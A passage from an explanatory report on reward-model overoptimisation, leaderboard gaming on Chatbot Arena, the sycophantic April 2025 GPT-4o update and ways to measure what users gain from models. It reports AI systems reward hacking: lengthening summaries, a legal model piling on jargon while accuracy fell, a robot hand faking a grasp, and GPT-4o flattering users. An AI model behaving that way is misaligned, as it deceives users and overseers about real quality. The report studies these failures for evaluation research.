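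The researchers found that their reward models were biased towards longer summaries. They had people make small edits to improve summaries, then checked whether the largest reward model preferred the edited version. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for a separate group of people. Training could therefore increase the reward by making summaries longer, although the paper does not show that length caused the collapse.

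The experiment used an early version of the reward model, and the models are now obsolete. The experiment is still some of the best evidence of overoptimisation because people judged the summaries before and after the peak.

### A gold model in place of people

Mapping the rise and fall precisely would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and OpenAI had trained it earlier on real people's choices. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised replies for a small model's score and checked them with the gold model. Because they had defined the gold score as the target,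 they could measure the target as often as they liked.

They tried two kinds of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-*n* selection, which generates *n* replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far either had moved from the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same replies. It is zero if the models are identical. For best-of-*n* selection it is

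$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the curves that best fitted the gold score were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both, α is the early gain for each unit of distance and β determines how quickly the gain turns into a loss. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty in the summary experiment.) If α is 1 and β is 0.2, values invented for illustration, best-of-*n* selection gives these results:

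| Replies to choose from | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The gold score peaks at about 1,400 replies. Generating more takes more compute and slowly lowers the gold score of the winning reply. Most of the benefit comes from the first ten replies, so stopping early loses little.

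Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it predicted the results well when they later ran the experiment with up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from the original than the other method did for the same improvement, and also moved it further before doing harm. A safe distance for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

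Larger reward models had a lower β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In the example above, halving β would double both the distance to the peak and its height. More training data helped too, but only above roughly 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data helped, but going through the same data four times didn't.

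When Gao and colleagues optimised a larger language model against the same reward model, it gained less because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance. A penalty like the one Stiennon and colleagues used made training stop earlier but did not raise the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the penalty may depend on their settings.

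No human judged the outcome of any of these experiments. The gold model was a proxy for the people whose choices had trained it, and a reply that it wrongly scored highly counted as a success. The paper acknowledges this and gives the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. All the reward models were based on GPT-3, so the gold model may have made some of the same errors as the smaller ones. If so, people would have noticed a decline sooner than the experiments suggest. The rise and fall are credible mainly because the labellers' judgements in the summary experiment had followed the same pattern.

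### Reward models in 2026

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons judged by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They then selected the best of up to 8,192 replies and recorded the highest gold score each reward model could reach. This peak score rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

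By their formula, this growth is very slow. Doubling the comparisons from 150,000 to 300,000 adds only about three-quarters as much as doubling them from 600 to 1,200. A logarithm fitted the results for the smallest reward model about equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but under either one a company would have to keep multiplying its data to keep improving. The researchers used the gold model to find each peak. A company that could only ask people would find it harder to know when to stop optimising.

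Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied creative writing, which has no right answer to check against. Their reward models were language models that chose the better of two stories, sometimes after writing out their reasoning. The gold model was trained on votes on Reddit stories, and its choices matched 79% of the votes on stories outside its training data.

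In one experiment, two models learned to write stories, one with a judge trained to reason before scoring and the other with a judge that had no special training. On a fixed test, the trained judge agreed with the gold model about 83% of the time and the untrained one 60%. The gold model also rated the writers on a scale like the one used for chess players. The writer with the trained judge was the better of the two at its peak of 803, but it then fell to 501, while the other finished at 542.

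In other comparisons too, a judge's accuracy on the fixed test was a poor guide to how good a writer it would train. Judges that reasoned before answering scored higher than judges that answered at once, but in seven of eight settings the writers they trained reached a lower peak. A judge with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better writer than a later version of itself with 82.3%. A reward model's test score is a benchmark score, and choosing a judge by it could produce a worse writer.

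The gold model compared only two stories at a time, so its ratings could not detect repetition across the whole set. In one of the runs without reasoning, 94% of the stories from the writer's highest-rated stage began with the same line, which anyone reading ten of them would notice. Raychev and colleagues also had a different language model compare some of the best stories produced under the two kinds of judge. It chose those produced under the judges without reasoning in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking.

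Neither of these studies asked people to judge the results. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tested a model on legal questions with known correct answers, which avoids relying on a gold model. As reinforcement learning raised the proxy score, the model wrote longer answers with more citations and legal jargon. On 320 questions kept out of training, its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. The paper describes the behaviour as strategic abstention, so some of the lost accuracy may come from questions the model avoided answering.

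Overoptimisation can also occur when a model is trained directly on people's choices between replies, without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that it can appear before the model has gone through its training data once.

### Picking a winner on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people type a request, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a score for each model. Developers quote these scores widely, so they have good reason to optimise them. Readers of the ranking want to know which model people would find better in use.

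*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these comparisons and found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only the score of the version they chose. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard, Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none.

Choosing the highest score selects partly for luck, as it did for the company in the previous section that released the best-rated of twenty assistants. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

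LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only the higher score is taking advantage of that noise.

The two sides also disagree about how much a company can gain by testing several versions of a model. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and report gains of about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 from testing twenty, which are hard to reconcile. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points once each version has 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

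A rough calculation suggests that luck alone would raise the top score among 27 equally good versions by about 20 points on average. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10, and the highest of 27 such scores would on average be two standard deviations too high. More votes would reduce both the margins of error and this overestimate.

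Any larger advantage would have to come from real differences between the versions. LMArena considers that a good thing because a benchmark should help companies find their best model. If the company releases the version that voters liked most, users may benefit. But the comparison with other companies is still unfair if they tested only one version.

Companies can also train on the requests they collect from the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed requests and a language model as the judge, so the result does not show that people's votes would change as much. The experiment still shows that a model can improve greatly on one kind of test without becoming much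 better in general.

Both sides have a stake in the argument, since several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena says that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could take part. It nevertheless promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. That rule would have covered Meta's 27 versions but not Google's 10. The fresh votes would help correct a score inflated by luck, but the scores of the rejected versions would stay private, and Singh and colleagues wanted every score published.

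### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Its announcement, quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, said that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard, which put it in second place. The version people could download was different, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

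Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation. In a statement that Willison also quotes, LMArena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons and changed its rules. Yann LeCun later told the Financial Times, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the results had been "fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's article *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

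Voters liked the experimental version, and perhaps people who wanted a chatty assistant would have been happy with it, so none of this shows that it was bad. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* notes that it fell from second to fifth place when LMArena adjusted for features such as length and formatting. Those features therefore explain only a small part of the gap between it and the released version in 32nd place, though the adjustment would not remove the effect of a friendlier tone. The ranking misled people mainly because it was for a different model from the one they could use.

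Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI engineer, became "a bit suspicious" of the leaderboard when a Gemini model ranked far above the rest but did worse in his own use, The Decoder reports. Claude 3.5 ranked much lower, but he found it one of the best models for everyday work. This is one person's experience, but everyday use is closer to what the ranking was supposed to predict than a vote on a single exchange is.

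### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become very sycophantic. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

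OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

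A small invented example shows how a signal can be harmless at a low weight and harmful at a higher one. Suppose an honest reply gets 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 for user approval, while a flattering reply gets 6 and 9. If *w* is the weight on approval, the total scores are

$$\text{honest} = 8(1-w) + 5w = 8 - 3w \qquad\qquad \text{flattering} = 6(1-w) + 9w = 6 + 3w$$

Training favours the honest reply while *w* is below one-third, but favours flattery once *w* rises above that, even though neither signal has changed. Several small changes to the training could together push *w* past one-third, even if each looked fine when OpenAI tested it separately.

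Before the release, most of OpenAI's checks gave good results. The automatic tests, which the company treats as a proxy for usefulness, "generally looked good". People also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares them with the rest. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times, report that users of this version were also more likely to come back each day.

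The warning came from people who had talked with the model at length. OpenAI says that some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged". The employees, however, said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to flatter and to prolong conversations, and had opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company chose the users' positive reactions over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong.

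Afterwards, OpenAI said problems with a model's behaviour or personality could now block a release, even when its metrics were good. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned trials with volunteers before some releases. It also said it would change how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted for more. This should help when users grow tired of flattery, though less when they keep enjoying it.

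Going back to the previous version did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI described that version as more balanced, but Altman wrote that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding, which it could test easily. Protecting those gains helped to preserve the sycophancy, which OpenAI could not yet measure.

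Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update was available for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases. The cases alone also can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August, flattered users less. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users, and circulated a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson told the newspaper that people come back to ChatGPT, which shows that it is useful to them. But daily return was also one of the measures on which the withdrawn update had done well.

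### Which failures were overoptimisation

Showing overoptimisation in the strict sense requires measuring the target several times as optimisation gets stronger, and finding that it rises and then falls. The experiments with summaries and gold models found this pattern. The other cases went wrong in different ways and needed different remedies.

| Case | What went wrong | What would have helped |
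|---|---|---|
| ROUGE for summaries | A weak proxy from the start, which also peaked early | A better proxy |
| Reward models for summaries and stories | Overoptimisation | Stopping earlier |
| Legal questions | Accuracy fell at every early check | A different reward |
| Private testing on Chatbot Arena | Selection for lucky scores | New votes after the choice |
| Llama 4 Maverick | The score belonged to another version | Testing the released version |
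| GPT-4o update | Probably too much weight on approval | A test for sycophancy |

Stopping training earlier would have done little to help the legal model. *Better Call Reward* reports the model's accuracy at three points in the first tenth of training, over which it fell from 50% to 44% and then to 33%. Those figures come from only 84 questions, and accuracy could have risen briefly before the first check. But an immediate decline is only one of several patterns that an imperfect proxy can produce. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists others, including steady improvement and a decline followed by a recovery.

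On Chatbot Arena, selection could inflate the published score without making the model worse. The Llama 4 episode is closer to gaming, because the tuning may have done exactly what Meta wanted, and the problem was how the company used the score.

GPT-4o is the hardest case to classify because OpenAI has not published measurements of sycophancy from before and after the update, or from the versions in between. Altman's remark suggests that the decline began at least one update earlier. Whether the update counts as overoptimisation also depends on the target. It succeeded if OpenAI wanted a model that people liked in a short trial, but it failed by OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, which already discouraged sycophancy.

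## How to measure the value users get

OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update because test results, users' reactions and return visits all looked good, and no test measured sycophancy. Researchers have five main ways to find out what users get from a model.

| Method | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Paired votes | Which of two answers a user prefers | The winner may still be useless, or may win on style |
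| Ratings after a task | How satisfied a user is with the work | Few people rate, and their standards change |
| Behavioural signals | What users accept, edit or come back to | The same action can follow success or failure |
| Randomised trials | The difference a model makes to a chosen result | Small trials miss modest gains, and the result may be the wrong one |
| Natural experiments | How results change when access to a model changes | Something else may have changed at the same time |

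Only trials and natural experiments can measure benefit. Votes, ratings and behavioural signals are much cheaper, so companies collect far more of them.

### Paired votes

On Chatbot Arena, people compare two answers instead of scoring each one, and they can vote for a tie or "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that it is hard to get a large crowd to score answers by a consistent standard. One person may give an answer seven out of ten while another gives it nine, but both can say which of two answers they prefer.

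To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single strength *s*. The probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

A program searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B, and B wins 60 of 100 against model C. The odds are 1.5 to 1 each time, so the formula puts A's odds against C at 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1. It predicts that A will win 69% of votes against C, even if no one has compared the two. This prediction can be wrong if people use the models for different things, because a single number can't describe the strength of a model that is good at code but bad at writing letters.

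Arena publishes the strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For a lead of *D* points,

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

With a lead of 50 points, 10 to the power of −0.125 is 0.75, so the probability that users prefer the higher-ranked model's answer is 1/1.75, or about 57%. Leaving ties aside, they would prefer the lower-ranked model's answer 43% of the time. With a lead of 10 points, the higher-ranked model would win 51.4% of the time. Reducing the margin of error to the size of the lead takes about 190 votes between the two models for a 50-point lead, and about 4,600 for a 10-point lead.

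Votes are a good way to learn which answer people prefer at first sight. They provide little evidence about long pieces of work, since the average Arena conversation had only 1.3 exchanges in early 2024. Like benchmark rankings, they don't show whether a model is good enough for a job.

### Adjusting for length and style

An answer may win votes because it is long or neatly formatted. *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the group that ran Arena at the time, describes an adjustment for length and Markdown, the code that produces headings, lists and bold text. Applying this adjustment changed the ranking.

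Such an adjustment adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model. For length alone, the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning becomes

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = (s_A - s_B) + \gamma \times (\text{difference in length})$$

The program uses all the votes to estimate γ, the effect of length, at the same time as the strengths. Suppose A wins 64% of votes against B, which is 0.58 on this logarithmic scale, and A's answers are usually twice as long. If doubling the length of an answer generally adds 0.40, the difference in strength is only 0.18, which gives an adjusted win rate of about 54%.

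*AlpacaEval*, a benchmark on which a language model chooses between answers, favoured longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates which answer the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. This raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98 and made it harder to gain points by making a model wordier. Arena voters were also free to reward length, so the improvement suggests that the AI judge had favoured long answers more than they did.

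But users may want some of the extra content in longer answers. Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that length affects judgements through the amount of information in an answer. If a model's answers about medicines are longer because they mention dangerous combinations, adjusting for length removes credit for those warnings. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with its adjustment for positive sentiment, since better answers may also have a more positive tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also adjusts for loading time. That makes sense for comparing the answers, but someone choosing a product will still have to wait for them.

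Without an adjustment for style, inaccurate answers can score too highly. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. The paper proposes scoring qualities such as accuracy separately, which made AI judges better at assessing facts but did not significantly improve crowd workers' ratings.

The votes alone can't show whether the extra length in an answer is padding or information. A researcher could find out by cutting the repetition from some long answers, keeping all the facts, and asking people to choose between the original and shortened versions. Until someone does this, it is safer to publish both the length-adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

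### Ratings after a task

A rating can cover a whole job if the researcher waits until the user has seen the result. Researchers usually ask one short question when a piece of work ends, record which model the user had, and compare the average ratings. Timing matters because the garden centre manager would have given five stars in the afternoon and perhaps one the next morning. Asking again a week later would catch some of these changes of mind.

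Individual ratings vary so much that the result of a handful of them depends more on who gave them than on the model. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) had 107 people work with nine assistants on maths problems or documents and rate the conversations out of ten. When two people used the same assistant to write about the same topic, their ratings differed 78.5% of the time, and by more than one point 41.9% of the time.

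People's standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of fixed model versions. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The same voters became harsher over time, so the rise can't be due only to newcomers with higher standards. But when people picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the start.

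The researchers could not read the requests, so people may have asked harder questions in ways the data did not capture. However, the trend hardly changed when they adjusted for language, subject and several measures of difficulty. A company's average rating may therefore fall from 4.2 to 4.0 in a year because its users have become more demanding, even if the model has not changed.

One way to correct for drift in scores is to keep some old, unchanged models in the comparison and subtract any drift they show. For each model, Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the drift from other models' votes and subtracted it from that model's own drift. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

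### Filling in the missing ratings

Most users never rate anything. In the PULSE study of coding agents, only about 5% of sessions had a rating. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that can also use the unrated sessions. A program predicts a rating for every session from what happened in it, and the sessions with real ratings show how far off the predictions are.

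$$\text{estimate} = \text{rated mean} + \lambda \times (\text{predicted mean, unrated} - \text{predicted mean, rated})$$

The weight λ determines how much of the correction to apply. Suppose users gave an average of 4.0 stars in the rated sessions. The program predicts an average of 3.9 for those same sessions and 3.7 for the unrated ones. With full weight on the correction, λ is 1 and the estimate is

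$$4.0 + 1 \times (3.7 - 3.9) = 3.8$$

The program's predictions were 0.1 too low where we can check them, so we add 0.1 to the 3.7 it predicted for everyone else.

Angelopoulos and colleagues gave the predictions full weight. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), chooses the weight, λ, from the data, so that poor predictions count for less. In this example, half weight would give 3.9, and zero weight would give the rated mean, 4.0.

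Using a metric alongside human judgements reduces the margin of error. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of human judgements a metric saves is roughly the square of its correlation with those judgements. A correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% of the judgements, and one of 0.3 saves about 9%. The paper derives this for comparisons between two systems, where the relevant correlation is between the difference in their metric scores and the difference in their human scores.

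Gao and colleagues tested the method on machine translation. When they used only an AI judge's scores, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between two systems about 30% of the time. When they combined the same scores with some human judgements, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals based on the human judgements alone.

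By this rule, PULSE's results look too good. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues report that predicted ratings made their confidence intervals about 40% narrower, which would require a correlation of about 0.8 between predicted and real ratings. In their tests, the best program's predictions had a correlation of only 0.29, enough to narrow the intervals by about 4%. One possible explanation is that they trained the program on some of the sessions they later used for the correction, which would make it seem more accurate than it was and the intervals too narrow. The method requires a program that has not learned from the ratings used to correct it.

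It also assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike, as they would be if a coin flip decided who gave a rating. Under that assumption, the gap between 3.9 and 3.7 arose because the rated sessions happened to go slightly better, and the correction removes this chance difference. If the gap persists over thousands of rated sessions, the two groups probably do differ. Full correction can still give the right average for the unrated sessions, but only if the program's predictions are off by the same amount in both groups.

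That condition fails when unhappy users leave without rating. Suppose the people who did not rate would have given 2.9 stars on average. Many of them closed the window after a short, polite exchange, and the program learned only from people who rated, so it still predicts 3.7. The correction adds 0.1 as before, and the estimate stays at 3.8, almost a full star too high. More sessions would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the estimate.

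Comparing two models doesn't necessarily cancel this error. If one model loses more of its unhappy users than the other, its average rating rises more. A better remedy is to pick some sessions at random and try hard to get a rating for each, for example by paying the users to answer.

### What users do

Behavioural signals cover users who never answer survey questions. A company can calculate an acceptance rate by dividing the number of suggestions people accept by the number it shows them. It can measure edits by comparing the accepted text with what remains later, and return visits by counting how many of this week's users come back the next week.

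Users may accept a model's output, edit it or return to the product whether the model succeeded or failed. Programmers in RealHumanEval often accepted code just to read it properly, so the code still there a minute later was a better guide than acceptance. Heavy editing may mean that a draft was bad or that it was good enough to be worth improving, and no editing may mean that nobody read it. If the garden centre manager had asked the model to help repair the customer list, the company would have counted a returning user.

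People's actions also don't match their opinions closely. PULSE found a weak link between star ratings and code uploads. Behavioural signals are therefore more useful for noticing that something has changed than for judging whether the change is good. If people suddenly delete twice as much of what they accept, somebody should read some of the sessions or ask the users why.

### Trials and natural experiments

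To run a randomised trial, a researcher chooses a result that matters to the user, such as correct invoices or exam marks. The researcher then randomly assigns some people or tasks to a model and others to an older model or none, and compares the results. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but the researcher can still choose the wrong result to measure. OpenAI randomised its test of the GPT-4o update, for example, but recorded what people liked.

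What a study can measure also depends on whether it assigns conversations or people to models. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues assigned each new conversation to one of two models, so the same person could use both. This is an efficient way to compare single sessions, but it can't reveal slow effects, such as a student learning less over a term. To study those, researchers must keep each student on one model for the whole term.

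Modest gains take large trials to detect. A common rule of thumb for the number of tasks needed in each group is

$$n \approx 16 \times \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{difference to detect}}\right)^2$$

which gives about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Suppose a task takes an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 45 minutes. Detecting a saving of six minutes takes about 900 tasks in each group, and detecting three minutes takes 3,600. Comparing people with themselves, or adjusting for forecasts as METR did, reduces the number.

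Sometimes an outside event assigns users to groups, as the export order did in Hua's study. An outage, or a release that reaches some countries first, could do the same.

Researchers can use natural experiments, such as outages, to study ordinary work, including by people who would refuse to give up a model for a trial. But losing a model briefly differs from never having had it. During a one-day outage, people may put off the jobs they normally give the model and catch up the next day. Measuring output only on the day of the outage would then overstate the model's value, so researchers should also measure it on the days that follow.

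### Whether AI can stand in for users

Researchers increasingly save money by using language models instead of people to evaluate models. An AI judge scores a model's output, and a simulated user talks to the model as a customer or student would. Either substitution could fail even if the other works.

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a personalised deep research tool, which reads scientific papers and writes a report with citations. It infers a profile of the user from papers they choose, then suggests ways to tailor the report before writing it. In tests with simulated users and AI judges, it came first among six systems on three of five measures.

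Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each while they used the tool on their own questions. The researchers were satisfied with 73% of what they judged. Their complaints included nine common faults that the earlier tests had missed. For instance, some suggestions would have narrowed a report too much, and some profiles turned a point from one paper into a claim about all of a person's work.

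To see whether AI judges could have caught these faults, the researchers matched each output that a user disliked with two that the same user liked. They gave four language models the same material the user saw, plus a definition of the fault and six examples, and had them predict the user's reaction. Always guessing "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time, and none of the four models did significantly better.

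The judges may still have detected some of what users disliked. A judge that spotted half of the disliked outputs and wrongly flagged a quarter of the liked ones would also be right exactly two-thirds of the time, and its warnings would be useful. Balepur and colleagues add that a better prompt, or a model trained on more feedback, might succeed. But a company relying on ready-made judges would not have found out what annoyed its users.

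Other studies also found that AI models are weak judges. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, 2025) reports that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or following instructions. In PULSE, three language models read whole sessions and predicted how users would rate them. Their predictions had correlations of 0.14 to 0.23 with users' ratings, compared with 0.29 for a simpler program trained on real ratings.

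The best evidence in favour of simulated users comes from *SimulatorArena*. Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user, and a language model rated the resulting conversations. They compared these ratings with real users' ratings, averaged over 27 combinations of assistant and type of task. The rank correlation was 0.61 for maths tutoring and 0.55 for writing documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when they told the simulator how a particular person wrote and behaved, such as how short their messages were. A simulated conversation cost about ten cents, compared with five to seven dollars for a real one.

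The judge did even better when it rated the real users' conversations, with correlations of 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing. Averaging probably explains much of the contrast with the deep research study. An AI judge can be wrong about many individuals and still be roughly right about which assistants people like, if its mistakes cancel out. Personalisation is a hard case because its success depends on the individual's reaction. The simulators also depended on real people, since their profiles came from real conversations.

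Simulated users are less reliable for estimating how often a model will succeed. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with 451 people. The same agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who were easier to serve. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer, and GPT-4o was polite three times as often as people were.

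Simulated users also tend to give away information too early. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who volunteers a phone number before the agent asks for it. The agent then passes a task meant to test whether it would ask, and its score doesn't reveal the problem. Volunteering information too early may also explain why simulated patients did better than real people in the British trial of medical assistants.

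Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A company that tested only with simulated users could miss a problem that affects those customers most.

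Real people's verdicts need checking as well. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures. The benchmark has known errors, which probably explain some of these disagreements. But it checks whether the agent made the right changes in the company's records, and a customer can leave happy without knowing that the refund never went through.

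Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. This seems right for routine development, but a claim about how satisfied users are, or how many tasks they complete, needs to be based on the results from people.

### Checking an offline metric

A company that wants to rely on an automatic score should first find out where the score goes wrong. The most informative cases are those where two metrics disagree, because users' reactions in those cases show which metric to trust.

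Suppose unit tests and an AI judge each label 1,000 pieces of code as good or bad. They agree on 700 and disagree on 300. The company picks 100 at random from each group and asks programmers to use the code without seeing either label. Where the metrics agree, both match the programmers 90% of the time. Where they disagree, the tests are right in 40% of cases and the judge in 60%. To find the overall accuracy, the company must weight each group by its true size:

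$$\text{tests} = 0.7 \times 90\% + 0.3 \times 40\% = 75\% \qquad \text{judge} = 0.7 \times 90\% + 0.3 \times 60\% = 81\%$$

Among the disagreements alone, the judge seemed 20 points better, but its overall advantage is 6.

The company should collect data on outcomes as well as opinions. It might ask the programmers how useful the code was, measure how long the job took, and check a month later whether the code had caused any faults. If the metric matches the opinions but not the outcomes, training on it could produce code that programmers rate as useful even though it slows them down or causes faults.

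The next step is to test the metric on new data, because a metric chosen for its fit to the first set will look better than it is. The new data should come from other users, other tasks and, if possible, newer models. Simulated users should likewise be improved using one set of human conversations and tested on another.

Finally, the company has to repeat the check after optimising a model for the metric, because the outputs will have changed. People should compare outputs from before and after training without knowing which is which. If the score has risen by ten points but they see no difference, the earlier validation no longer applies.

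### Why a high correlation can fail on close models

Developers often defend a benchmark by pointing to its high correlation with users' votes across many models. Such a correlation depends heavily on how much the models differ. Suppose a metric equals a model's true usefulness plus an independent error. If usefulness has a standard deviation of *s* across the models and the error has a standard deviation of *e*, the correlation is

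$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

With a mixture of weak and strong models, *s* might be 10 points and *e* might be 2, which gives a correlation of 0.98. For two good models that are one point apart, the error in the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points, because each score has its own error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the metric ranks the better model first only about 64% of the time. Among a group of strong models with a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation drops to 0.45, although the metric is just as accurate.

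In *SimulatorArena*, Dou and colleagues used simulated users to rate 18 assistants on document writing. The weakest scored 5.57 out of 10 for the conversation, and the other 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10. Real users had also given similar ratings to most of the nine assistants they tried for this task, apart from two weak ones. Weak assistants are easy to tell from the rest, so identifying them is little evidence that a gap of 0.02 at the top is meaningful.

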